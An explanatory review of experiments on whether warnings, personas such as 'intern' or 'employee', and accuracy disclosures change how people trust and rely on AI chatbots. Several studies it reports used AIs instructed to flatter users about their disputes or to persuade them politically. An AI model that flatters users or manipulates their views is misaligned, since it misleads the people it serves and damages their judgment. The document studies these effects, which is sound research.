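Chatbots can mislead people without getting any facts wrong. One way is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are in the wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited people who had been in a dispute such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. The 2,610 participants in the final analysis each discussed their own dispute with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, in one of three versions, and a fourth group saw no banner:

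- **AI disclosure:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy warning:** after a first sentence identifying the chatbot as AI, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Sycophancy warning with consequences:** the same two sentences, and a third telling users that research has found such behaviour to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its morals fell by *d* = 0.16 to 0.18, and trust in its performance and ratings of its objectivity fell by 0.11. People who saw these banners were also slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood and validated as people who saw no banner.

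None of the banners reliably changed what people thought about their dispute. With the two sycophancy warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09, and neither change was significant. Their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a much more positive result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their 3,208 American participants answered questions about their views on a political topic, talked to an AI instructed to change those views, and then answered the same questions again. In the first experiment, the topic was housing policy and the AI was GPT-4.1. In the second, the topic was one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, and the AI was Grok 4.5.

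Before the conversation, some participants read a warning of just under 60 words. It said that AI models can make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

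In the second experiment, a third group read the same warning and also learned which side the AI would take, for example that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with a particular statement. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5. The difference between the two was not significant.

The extra detail may still have mattered. The 95% intervals for both effects run from about zero to between six and seven points. The reported test of the difference between them implies an interval of roughly three points in either direction, which is almost as large as the effect of either warning. Knowing the AI's side could therefore have nearly doubled the protection or removed most of it, and this experiment could easily have missed either change.

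Orchinik and Rand's "general" warning and the two sycophancy banners are all targeted warnings in the sense used here, because each names a particular kind of failure. The more specific version of the general warning added the AI's goal in that conversation, which is useful but gives no information about which of the AI's claims are weak. Neither experiment compares a blanket warning with capability disclosure.

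### Possible reasons for the different results

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers expressed their findings. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, but this was only about two points on a 100-point scale, on average across the two experiments. Orchinik and Rand could calculate a percentage because they measured people's views before and after the conversation. The percentage is rough, though, because the AI usually argued against the person's starting view, and people with strong views tend to give slightly milder answers when asked again. Some of the change may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI.

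Ibrahim and colleagues could not calculate what percentage of the flattery's effect was undone. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot and judged their own behaviour only afterwards, so the experiment didn't measure how much the flattery had influenced them. If the flattery had raised people's belief that they were right by, say, *d* = 0.2, a fall of 0.09 would have undone nearly half of that increase.

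The data don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to call a banner ineffective only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement of *d* = 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by this standard. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer for willingness to make amends, at least for the longest banner, where the interval stopped at 0.09.

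The warnings also differed in content. The political one told people that the AI might have a motive, and Orchinik and Rand based its design on research showing that people resist persuasion once they recognise the intent behind it. The sycophancy banners described a habit without mentioning a motive. The economics experiments are weak evidence that motive matters. The first caution covered only bias and invention, and it had no visible effect on the article's influence. The second also mentioned people who use AI to mislead others, and it came closer to having an effect. But the second caution was also longer, and the article was different.

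A simpler explanation is that people had to do different things to follow the two warnings. Most people in the political experiments could resist the AI by keeping the opinion they already had. People in the sycophancy experiment had the much harder task of considering that they might have behaved badly, just after a sympathetic AI had assured them that they hadn't. A warning may work mainly by giving people a reason to do what they would like to do anyway. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could warn people about an AI that argues for the political views they already hold.

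Timing is a weaker explanation. The political warning came before the conversation, when people could still decide how to approach it, while the sycophancy banners stayed on screen throughout the chat, and people may have stopped noticing them. But the long cautions about AI-generated information also came first, and they did not significantly reduce the article's influence. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show one group a warning before the conversation and another group the same warning during the conversation.

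Ibrahim and colleagues offer further explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. People may also believe that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may make users wrongly feel that they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

In both experiments, trust was a poor guide to the AI's influence on people. The sycophancy warnings lowered trust but had little effect on how people judged their disputes, while the persuasion warning had no significant effect on trust but kept people closer to their original views. A company that used a trust questionnaire to choose between these warnings would probably pick the less effective one.

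Resisting persuasion is also different from calibrated reliance. Every AI in the political experiments was trying to persuade, and most of the issues have reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was no correct answer to move towards. A warning that halves the effect of a misleading argument might also halve the effect of a sound one. For example, conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and a warning that weakened this effect would do harm. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this and call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning instead of more skeptical in general. The sycophancy experiment has the same limitation, because the researchers could not independently determine who was right in each dispute.

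### Skepticism, verification and reliance

A warning has to work through several steps before it changes a decision, and it can fail at any of them. In a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three of these steps: skepticism, verification and, last, reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which may or may not reveal the error.

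A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline, for example, may suspect that the answer is outdated, which is skepticism. She may check the election office's website, which is verification, and it succeeds if she finds the right page. Reliance is whether she then acts on the chatbot's date. She could also skip checking and either use the date despite her doubts or reject it.

Most experiments measure only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. When a warning doesn't change reliance, it is therefore usually unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and found no mistakes. The medical students who more often explained their disagreement with ChatGPT may have become more skeptical without changing their decisions, but the trial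 did not measure skepticism separately.

This gap matters most for blanket warnings, which depend on people checking the AI's answers. Several of the experiments made checking difficult. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, so people could verify the AI's advice only by thinking it through. People in the sycophancy experiment could not look up whether they had treated a friend badly. The classroom test came closest to normal use, since students could compare the tutor's answers with their course material, and there the reminders seemed to help. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much a warning can help someone who has a search engine and a few minutes to check.

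These experiments may also overestimate the effect of warnings. Participants tend to read what researchers show them, and half of those in the LSAT and jar experiment finished in under ten minutes, which left them no time to get used to the warning and start ignoring it.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed evidence. They base this largely on the medical trial and the economics experiments, so their conclusion does not independently support the findings above. Their review appeared in June 2026, three months before the political experiments. They found more reliable effects for features that, unlike warnings, make checking easier, such as links to sources.

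They consider more targeted information promising, mainly because Cabrera and others found in 2023 that people used an AI better when given descriptions of where it tends to fail. But there are few such studies, and none in the review compared topics where AI is error-prone with topics where it is dependable. Researchers have not yet shown that knowing AI often gets citations or drug doses wrong makes people check them more carefully.

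## Experiments on describing an AI as a kind of person or worker

People who call a chatbot an intern usually hope that users will expect less of it and check its work. Researchers have tested several times how such descriptions affect expectations, with mixed results. They have less often observed how people then respond to good and bad answers.

### Warmth and competence

A persona description draws on the way people judge strangers. In 2002 the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, in which people judge others mainly on warmth (good nature and sincerity) and competence (intelligence, responsibility and skill). People judge warmth first, because they want to know whether a stranger means them harm, and then consider whether the stranger could act on those intentions. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust,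 applies both criteria to AI, treating competence as whether a system does what its users need and warmth as whether it seems to mean well by them.

A persona implies how warm and how competent an AI is, whether or not the writer intends it to. "Toddler" suggests warmth and little competence, while "shrewd executive" suggests competence and little warmth. An error rate for a particular task doesn't indicate warmth at all.

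### A travel bot introduced as a toddler

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) used the model to choose personas for a travel bot. Online workers rated possible personas for warmth and competence, and the researchers picked one for each combination of high and low. The "toddler" was warm but not competent, the "shrewd travel executive" was competent but not warm, the "trained professional travel assistant" was both, and the "inexperienced teenager" was neither.

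Participants read a one-line description of what the bot was "modeled after", or saw no persona, and then used the bot to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Five customer-support workers posed as the bot, typing replies in a neutral tone from a fixed database of flights and hotels. They did not know which persona each participant had seen. The researchers analyzed data from 140 people after excluding 13 who suspected that they were talking to a human.

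The table gives average ratings out of 5. The last row comes from a separate study of 80 people, who read about a bot but never used it.

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to adopt the bot, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |
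| Willingness to try it, without having used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Khadpe and colleagues tested two rival theories. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect, so a bot should get better reviews when it is introduced as a professional. Contrast theory holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so the same bot should get better reviews when it is introduced as a toddler. The results for competence fit contrast theory, as people who expected little liked the bot more. However, an analysis of the words used in the chats found no significant differences between the groups.

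Warmth had weaker effects that were closer to assimilation. People were more willing to cooperate with the warm personas than with the cold ones (4.23 compared with 3.85), but no more willing to adopt them. They also wrote more to the warm personas, an average of 101 words compared with 82, and spent about four minutes longer with them. They used some of that time to find out what the bot could do by asking about things like luggage and hotel facilities. A friendly persona might therefore help users discover an AI's limits for themselves, though the researchers did not test what people had learned.

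Usability ratings rose after use by 1.61 points for the low-competence personas (the toddler and the teenager) and by 0.48 for the high-competence ones (the executive and the professional), so both groups did better than people had expected. These averages suggest a milder effect than Khadpe and colleagues describe when they argue that users are less forgiving of mistakes by a supposedly competent bot. The high-competence personas also did little to raise expectations, since people who saw no persona already expected 2.99.

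A further experiment gives some idea of how an intern persona might have done. It tested five fairly warm personas of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Willingness to adopt the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the "young student", 3.45 for the "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler scored significantly higher than the other three, but no other differences were statistically significant, including those involving the remaining persona, a "middle schooler". Most interns are students or recent graduates, and neither of those personas did reliably better than the professional.

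People who saw no persona rated the bot about as competent as a recent graduate. The recent-graduate persona therefore best matched their experience, but it brought no clear benefit. People were keenest to adopt the bot when it was described as a toddler. That persona was the least accurate, because experienced customer-support workers were operating the bot. A company that chose a persona by how much users liked the product afterwards could easily choose a false one.

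Describing the bot as a toddler could also put people off using it. Participants in the main experiment used the toddler bot because the researchers paid them to, but people with a free choice were much less willing to try it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent persona and lowering their expectations once they start talking to the bot, for example by having it mention that it is still learning. That might help a company keep its customers, but it would help users judge the bot only if both messages were true.

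The experiment measured what people thought of the bot and whether they would use it again. It did not measure reliance on right and wrong advice, because it included no deliberately wrong advice. Every bot also performed at the same human level, so it is unclear how people would treat a bot described as a "toddler" if it booked the wrong flights. Low expectations might even make reliance worse, because a user who is pleasantly surprised by the first few answers from an "intern" could stop checking the rest. The higher ratings for an identical service make that a reasonable worry.

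### Bad descriptions of an imaginary AI

A persona can lower expectations only if people take the description seriously, and they don't always do so. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They believed they were testing an AI that would measure their stress through electrodes on their fingers and adjust the pace of the task to match, but there was no AI.

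About half the participants read that the system was reliable and had improved people's performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups were optimistic. Averaged across the estimates they made before and after the task, participants put their scores at 142 out of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They did perform slightly better when the screen said the AI was on, getting 90.1% of answers correct compared with 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues compare this to a placebo effect in medicine.

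The experiment is weaker evidence that negative descriptions have no effect. On a seven-point question about overall performance, people who read the negative description rated the AI about 0.46 points lower than those who read the positive one. The 95% interval ran from 1 point lower to 0.06 points higher. In a later questionnaire, they also gave lower average ratings on all seven statements about the AI, but only the difference on whether it made the task easier was statistically clear. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

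A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that such descriptions can fail because some people do not take them in. Everyone read the negative description, but about half could continue only after answering questions about it correctly. That group expected the AI to bring them only about 3 extra correct answers, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the others expected about 20. People who understood the description still expected to be faster and to do better overall, but by less than the others did. Kloft and colleagues treat this remaining optimism as a bias in favour of AI, but some of the optimism in the other group seems to have come from people who had not taken in the description.

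Surprisingly, the word "toddler" lowered expectations, while a paragraph of direct criticism largely did not. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but a single vivid word may be harder to skim past than a paragraph. People may also have doubted that anyone would test a system known to make its users perform worse. Findings on imaginary AI also vary. In a simple movement task, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that labelling a system as AI raised people's expectations but did not improve their results.

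### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring reliance in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and emphasised the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

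In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then answered questions about language models. The companion video made people attribute more mental abilities to the models, such as intentions or memory (an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else). People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31).

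In August 2025, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, and answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Theta was wrong half the time. Half of its responses, right and wrong alike, contradicted themselves, for instance by saying a dive was possible and then mentioning a complete ban on diving there.

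The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The figure was 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video, 77% after the companion video and 76% without a video. The tool video had produced more trust than the companion video nine months earlier, but it did not produce more reliance.

The machine video did change how people treated contradictions. Across all the groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its contradictory ones. Those who watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. This sharper distinction is what better resolution would look like, but it could not help people much in this experiment because Theta was right half the time whether or not it contradicted itself. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a sign that something is wrong, so noticing it would be more useful.

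Chen and colleagues did not test whether the videos affected responses to correct and incorrect answers differently. Overall, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers had chosen questions few people could answer unaided, and they suspect participants started with some false beliefs.

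The machine video may also have helped mainly because it explained how language models work, which could have made people more alert to contradictions whatever the models were called. The tool video came closest to capability disclosure because it discussed suitable tasks. In the earlier study, it made people more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted, with an average of 5.39 out of 7 compared with 4.70 for people who watched no video. But knowing which tasks suit an AI does not necessarily help people notice where it performs badly.

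An AI can also speak in a persona. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a voice assistant that guided experienced operators through maintenance tasks at a pharmaceutical company. It spoke either as a supportive colleague or as the machine under repair, in a curt first person. The two versions produced no significant differences in trust, workload or usability. Some workers found the machine persona cold or even aggressive, and one became angry and "defiant". Vasiliu and Guarese think a little such friction might reduce over-reliance, but they leave open whether the gain would justify the extra complexity.

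At the start of each task, the assistant asked participants for the secure personal password they had been given, and nearly all of them said it aloud. This was Vasiliu and Guarese's most striking result, and it may have had nothing to do with personas. They suggest that workers trusted the assistant partly because their employer had endorsed it.

### AI employees

An employer's endorsement may also matter in an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, they recruited 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance from the United States, Canada and the European Union. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the supposed author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3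 or a human employee called Alex.

Across the 813 reliable responses, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The label did have an effect among managers whose organisation charts already list AI agents, roughly 23% of the sample. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers caught about 16% fewer errors when the author was described as an AI employee than when it was described as an AI tool, and were more likely to ask someone else to check the work. The label made little difference for other managers.

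Two accounts make the effect sound more general by omitting that the drop in error detection was concentrated in a minority of firms. O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) says that people caught 18% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to send questionable work to a manager. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) also gives the 18% figure, and adds that the share of accountability assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points while the share assigned to the AI rose by 8.

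If 23% of the 813 responses came from firms with AI on the chart, that is about 190 responses, or about 60 for each supposed author. The comparison within those firms is still fair, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. But an effect in one small group, without a significant effect overall, is more likely to be a fluke than one found across the whole sample. Firms that put AI on the chart probably also differ from others in ways unrelated to the labels, so the experiment can't show that the chart itself made managers careless.

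Wiles thinks managers who passed the work on felt that checking it was no longer their responsibility, not necessarily that the work was good. She told HCAMag that someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to think that Steve made it. She also suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee.

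If that is right, a persona can reduce checking without making anyone think more highly of the AI. Khadpe and colleagues' personas differed in how capable they sounded, but "employee" mainly describes a place in an organisation. "Intern" suggests both modest ability and a place in an organisation, so users might expect more mistakes from an AI described that way but feel less responsible for finding them.

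The result also weakens the main argument for the intern persona, which is that people already know to check an intern's work. HCAMag reports that managers gave the documents the expected careful scrutiny only when they thought a human had written them. Calling the AI an employee did not prompt the same scrutiny. "Intern" could still work better than "employee" because the word implies supervision, but Wiles and her colleagues did not test it.

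A second reviewer may find what the first one missed, so sending work to one isn't always a failure. But it uses up time that the AI was supposed to save, and people ask for it more readily when they don't bear the cost. Krass reports that 98% of the control group wanted another review when it was free and 45% when it was costly.

Companies that call AI an employee often hope that staff will be more willing to use it. Kropp, Bedard, Wiles and colleagues found that the label did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI. Wiles recommends making a named person responsible for each agent's work, which doesn't require giving the agent a persona or listing its weaknesses.

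### Does "intern" undersell AI?

Some critics think the intern comparison makes people too cautious. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, argued in November 2024 that it leads people to use AI in very constrained ways. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that the best models of the time were probably better than any intern readers might hire, "but also weirder". He proposed treating AI as an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and comes highly recommended, but whose abilities are unclear.

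Mollick gave no experimental evidence for his opinion, but Khadpe and colleagues' results give it some support. People were much less willing to try a bot with a low-competence persona, and not trying a tool at all is an extreme case of under-reliance. Mollick's objection has also grown stronger as models have improved, because they can now do work that very few interns could, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

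His replacement description is still a persona, but a more specific one. "Forgets everything" is close to a targeted warning, because it implies that users should supply the background each time. Specific descriptions like this can go out of date, though, since some chatbots can now remember earlier conversations. The remark about unclear abilities gives people a reason to test the AI for themselves. It is unclear whether "coworker" would also make them feel less responsible for the AI's work, as "employee" may have done in some firms.

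Searches for an experiment that compared a cautionary persona with information about particular tasks found none. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give a travel bot one of four introductions of about the same length, all shown at the same moment:

| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | "This bot sounds sure of itself but is sometimes wrong." | "Treat this bot like an overconfident intern." |
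| **Specific** | "This bot compares hotels well but often gets baggage rules wrong." | "Treat this bot like an intern who compares hotels well but often gets baggage rules wrong." |

Each group would then receive a mixture of right and wrong advice about hotels and baggage. Comparing the columns would show the effect of the persona, and comparing the rows the effect of the detail. The researchers should also ask about a topic that none of the introductions mentions, such as visas, to see whether the persona helps people there or discourages them from following good advice.

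## Experiments on telling users where an AI succeeds and fails

Information about where an AI succeeds and fails should show people which of its answers deserve more doubt, which blanket warnings cannot do. In the experiments that measured people's decisions, this information usually improved those decisions, but by less than it could have. Some people did not know what to do instead of following the AI, and others underused a good system even after learning how good it was.

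### Accuracy on an AI's weak cases

Blanchard and colleagues based their optimism about targeted information mainly on an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The experiment resembles the worked example of type A and type B tasks because the AI was good at most of its work but bad at recognisable parts of it.

Each of 225 online workers labelled 30 satellite images, bird photographs or hotel reviews that might be fake. For each task, one group worked alone. A second group read beforehand that an AI was 90% accurate, then saw its answer beside each item. A third group saw the same information and, on 10 of the 30 items, also saw a sentence about the AI's record on that type of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

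The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its errors. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak category and one of five in the other. For reviews, the weak categories were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. The sentence appeared beside the items it described, so participants didn't have to remember or recognise the categories, whereas someone reading a document would have to.

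People given the AI's answers and the descriptions did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and from 0 to 16 for birds. People given the AI's answers and the 90% figure, but no descriptions, did not do significantly better than people working alone in any task. Comparing the two groups that had the AI shows what the descriptions added, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But each group had only 25 people, or about 23 after exclusions, and the intervals extended roughly eight points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

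The descriptions made a significant difference in only one of the six weak categories (two in each task), the woodpeckers. The AI kept confusing the red-bellied woodpecker with the red-headed one. People who saw its answers without a description were significantly worse at identifying these birds than people with no AI. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answers, so the description seems to have undone the harm.

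The woodpecker description may have worked because it also helped people find the right answer. If an AI confuses two birds 80% of the time, the sensible response is usually to choose the other bird. People could do something similar with reviews, since each was either genuine or fake. If the AI correctly classifies 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, a user who reverses its answers on those reviews will be right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak categories and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. People with the descriptions got about 70%, slightly less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

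Cabrera and colleagues suspect that these people did not know whether to override the AI. They may also have taken a low percentage as advice to use their own judgment, which was little better than chance on this task (people working alone got 56% right). A sentence such as "When the AI calls one of these reviews fake, the review is usually genuine" might have helped more than the percentage.

The researchers also argue that marking the AI's weak cases made people rely on it more for everything else. If so, a targeted warning could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. The evidence for their claim is thin. On the ordinary items, both groups with the AI did better than people working alone, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups. The descriptions also didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether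 they wanted to use it again.

Another problem with the comparison is that the overall figure was misleading. Everyone with the AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%, because the researchers had concentrated its weak cases in a short session. The descriptions therefore corrected a false impression as well as adding detail. People who had read the true figure might have been more careful without any descriptions. People also saw the overall figure at the start but the descriptions at the moment of decision.

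Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons for describing a weakness to users instead of fixing it. The training data needed to fix it can be expensive or hard to find, and fixing one weakness often causes others.

### Accuracy figures for whole systems

A single accuracy figure is simpler than a list of the kinds of cases an AI often gets wrong. Like a blanket warning, it applies equally to every answer, but users can also judge from it how cautious to be.

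Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of telling people an AI's accuracy in an experiment with 545 Americans. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was genuine in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were correct. About half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

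| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy shown | Change in own accuracy, AI's accuracy hidden | Change in own accuracy, AI's accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who did not know the AI's accuracy switched their answers about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right on three of the five transcripts. Telling people the AI's accuracy reduced switching when the AI was worse than they expected, and made no significant difference when it matched their expectations. With the worst AI, it also prevented a significant loss in their own accuracy. The value of disclosing accuracy therefore depends partly on what people already believe, which a company could find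 out by asking.

Disclosing each AI's accuracy did not fully correct how people relied on it. The worst AI did worse than choosing at random among the three contestants, but people who knew its accuracy still switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts. People also relied too little on the best AI. Their own guesses on those transcripts were right about 37% of the time, and they would have done much better by always adopting the AI's guess. The final answers of those who knew its accuracy were right 46% of the time.

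The likely reason is that people misjudged their own accuracy. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, so an AI that was right 60% of the time seemed no better than they were. The AI's accuracy figure was correct, but people also needed to know how well they did without the AI, which even a perfect capability disclosure does not provide.

Accuracy figures can also help people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about loan applications, hotel reviews and images of possible skin cancer. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether it was correct and were shown ten new systems, so they could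 not find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score from tests. Every system with a low score was bad, but one in three bad systems had a high score, as a real system might if its tests did not resemble real use. A group of 30 people also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed all the bad systems.

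The table shows how much the accuracy scores could have helped participants and how much they did. The middle columns are calculated from the researchers' settings. The last column shows the participants' extra earnings converted into correct decisions.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from the high scorers | Extra correct decisions per ten when people saw the scores |
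|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they delegated. When nine systems were bad, people who saw no information or only the scores delegated about a third of their decisions. That was too many, because even the systems with high scores were usually wrong, and people in earlier studies got 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own.

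Erlei and colleagues tested all three levels of information only in this worst market. Compared with names alone, full information raised earnings by the equivalent of about three correct decisions in ten, while accuracy scores made no significant difference. People saw both kinds of information by moving the cursor over a system while they were deciding, so the comparison between partial and full information shows the value of extra content without a change in timing. However, the extra content was unusually powerful because it identified good systems with certainty, which few real documents could do.

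People with full information almost always avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating every decision to a good system would have earned them the equivalent of about five more correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The lie-detection results make overconfidence plausible, but we cannot tell from this experiment which of these explanations apply.

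Every market had at least one good system, so fully informed people should have been able to do equally well in the other two markets. The researchers did not test this. Their accuracy scores also compare systems without showing where any one of them is weak. Scores like these could help a voter choose a chatbot, but not decide which questions to ask it.

### Limitations explained before use

Companies often describe an AI's limits before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of introduction with 418 people in the United Kingdom. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, which gives users information about how it reached an answer.) Participants rated an AI's predictions about whether 15 skin marks were melanoma, a kind of cancer. They did not have to act on the predictions, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance.

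Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. A limitations group also saw one of each and learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Surprisingly, the limitations group trusted the individual predictions more than the group with no examples did, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. No other group's ratings differed reliably from those of the group with no examples. People may have found the AI more credible because its makers were open about a flaw, though the researchers did not test that explanation. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference between the two groups disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as people's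 existing tendency to trust AI.

The introduction also affected calibration, but inconsistently, and it did not clearly improve it. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of how well the AI had performed. The limitations group and the group with no examples differed significantly on three of these comparisons for trust and on four for people's estimates of the AI's accuracy.

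The images that participants saw appeared to affect how well calibrated their trust was far more than the introduction did. Each participant received one of five sets of images, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured calibration. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so someone who rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. In the trust ratings themselves, the images explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

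The main analysis also used each person's average across the 15 cases, so it shows little about resolution. The information about the AI's limitation was specific, but it was not well suited to improving resolution, because knowing that the AI is sensitive to altered photographs gave people no obvious way to tell which of these predictions were wrong.

### Learning from experience instead

Companies would have less need to disclose an AI's strengths and weaknesses if people could learn them by using it. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never found out which marks were cancerous, so they had little to learn from.

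*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people need to see the correct answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's original answer.

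In that last conversation, the AI persuaded 95% of students if it had been right all along, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had chosen a question on which each student felt unsure. Students had learned something from the AI's record, but most still followed an AI that had been wrong four times out of four. In an exit survey, students who had used this AI rated it an average of 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things, so many of them knew it was unreliable.

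A good record created a different danger, that students would trust the AI too much. When an AI that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 students. Overall, the AI persuaded students of true answers 76% of the time and false ones 82% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The quality of its arguments apparently did little to help students tell true answers from false ones.

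All the students had read a blanket warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Most of them still followed a consistently wrong AI. The experiment had no group without the warning, so we cannot tell whether it helped.

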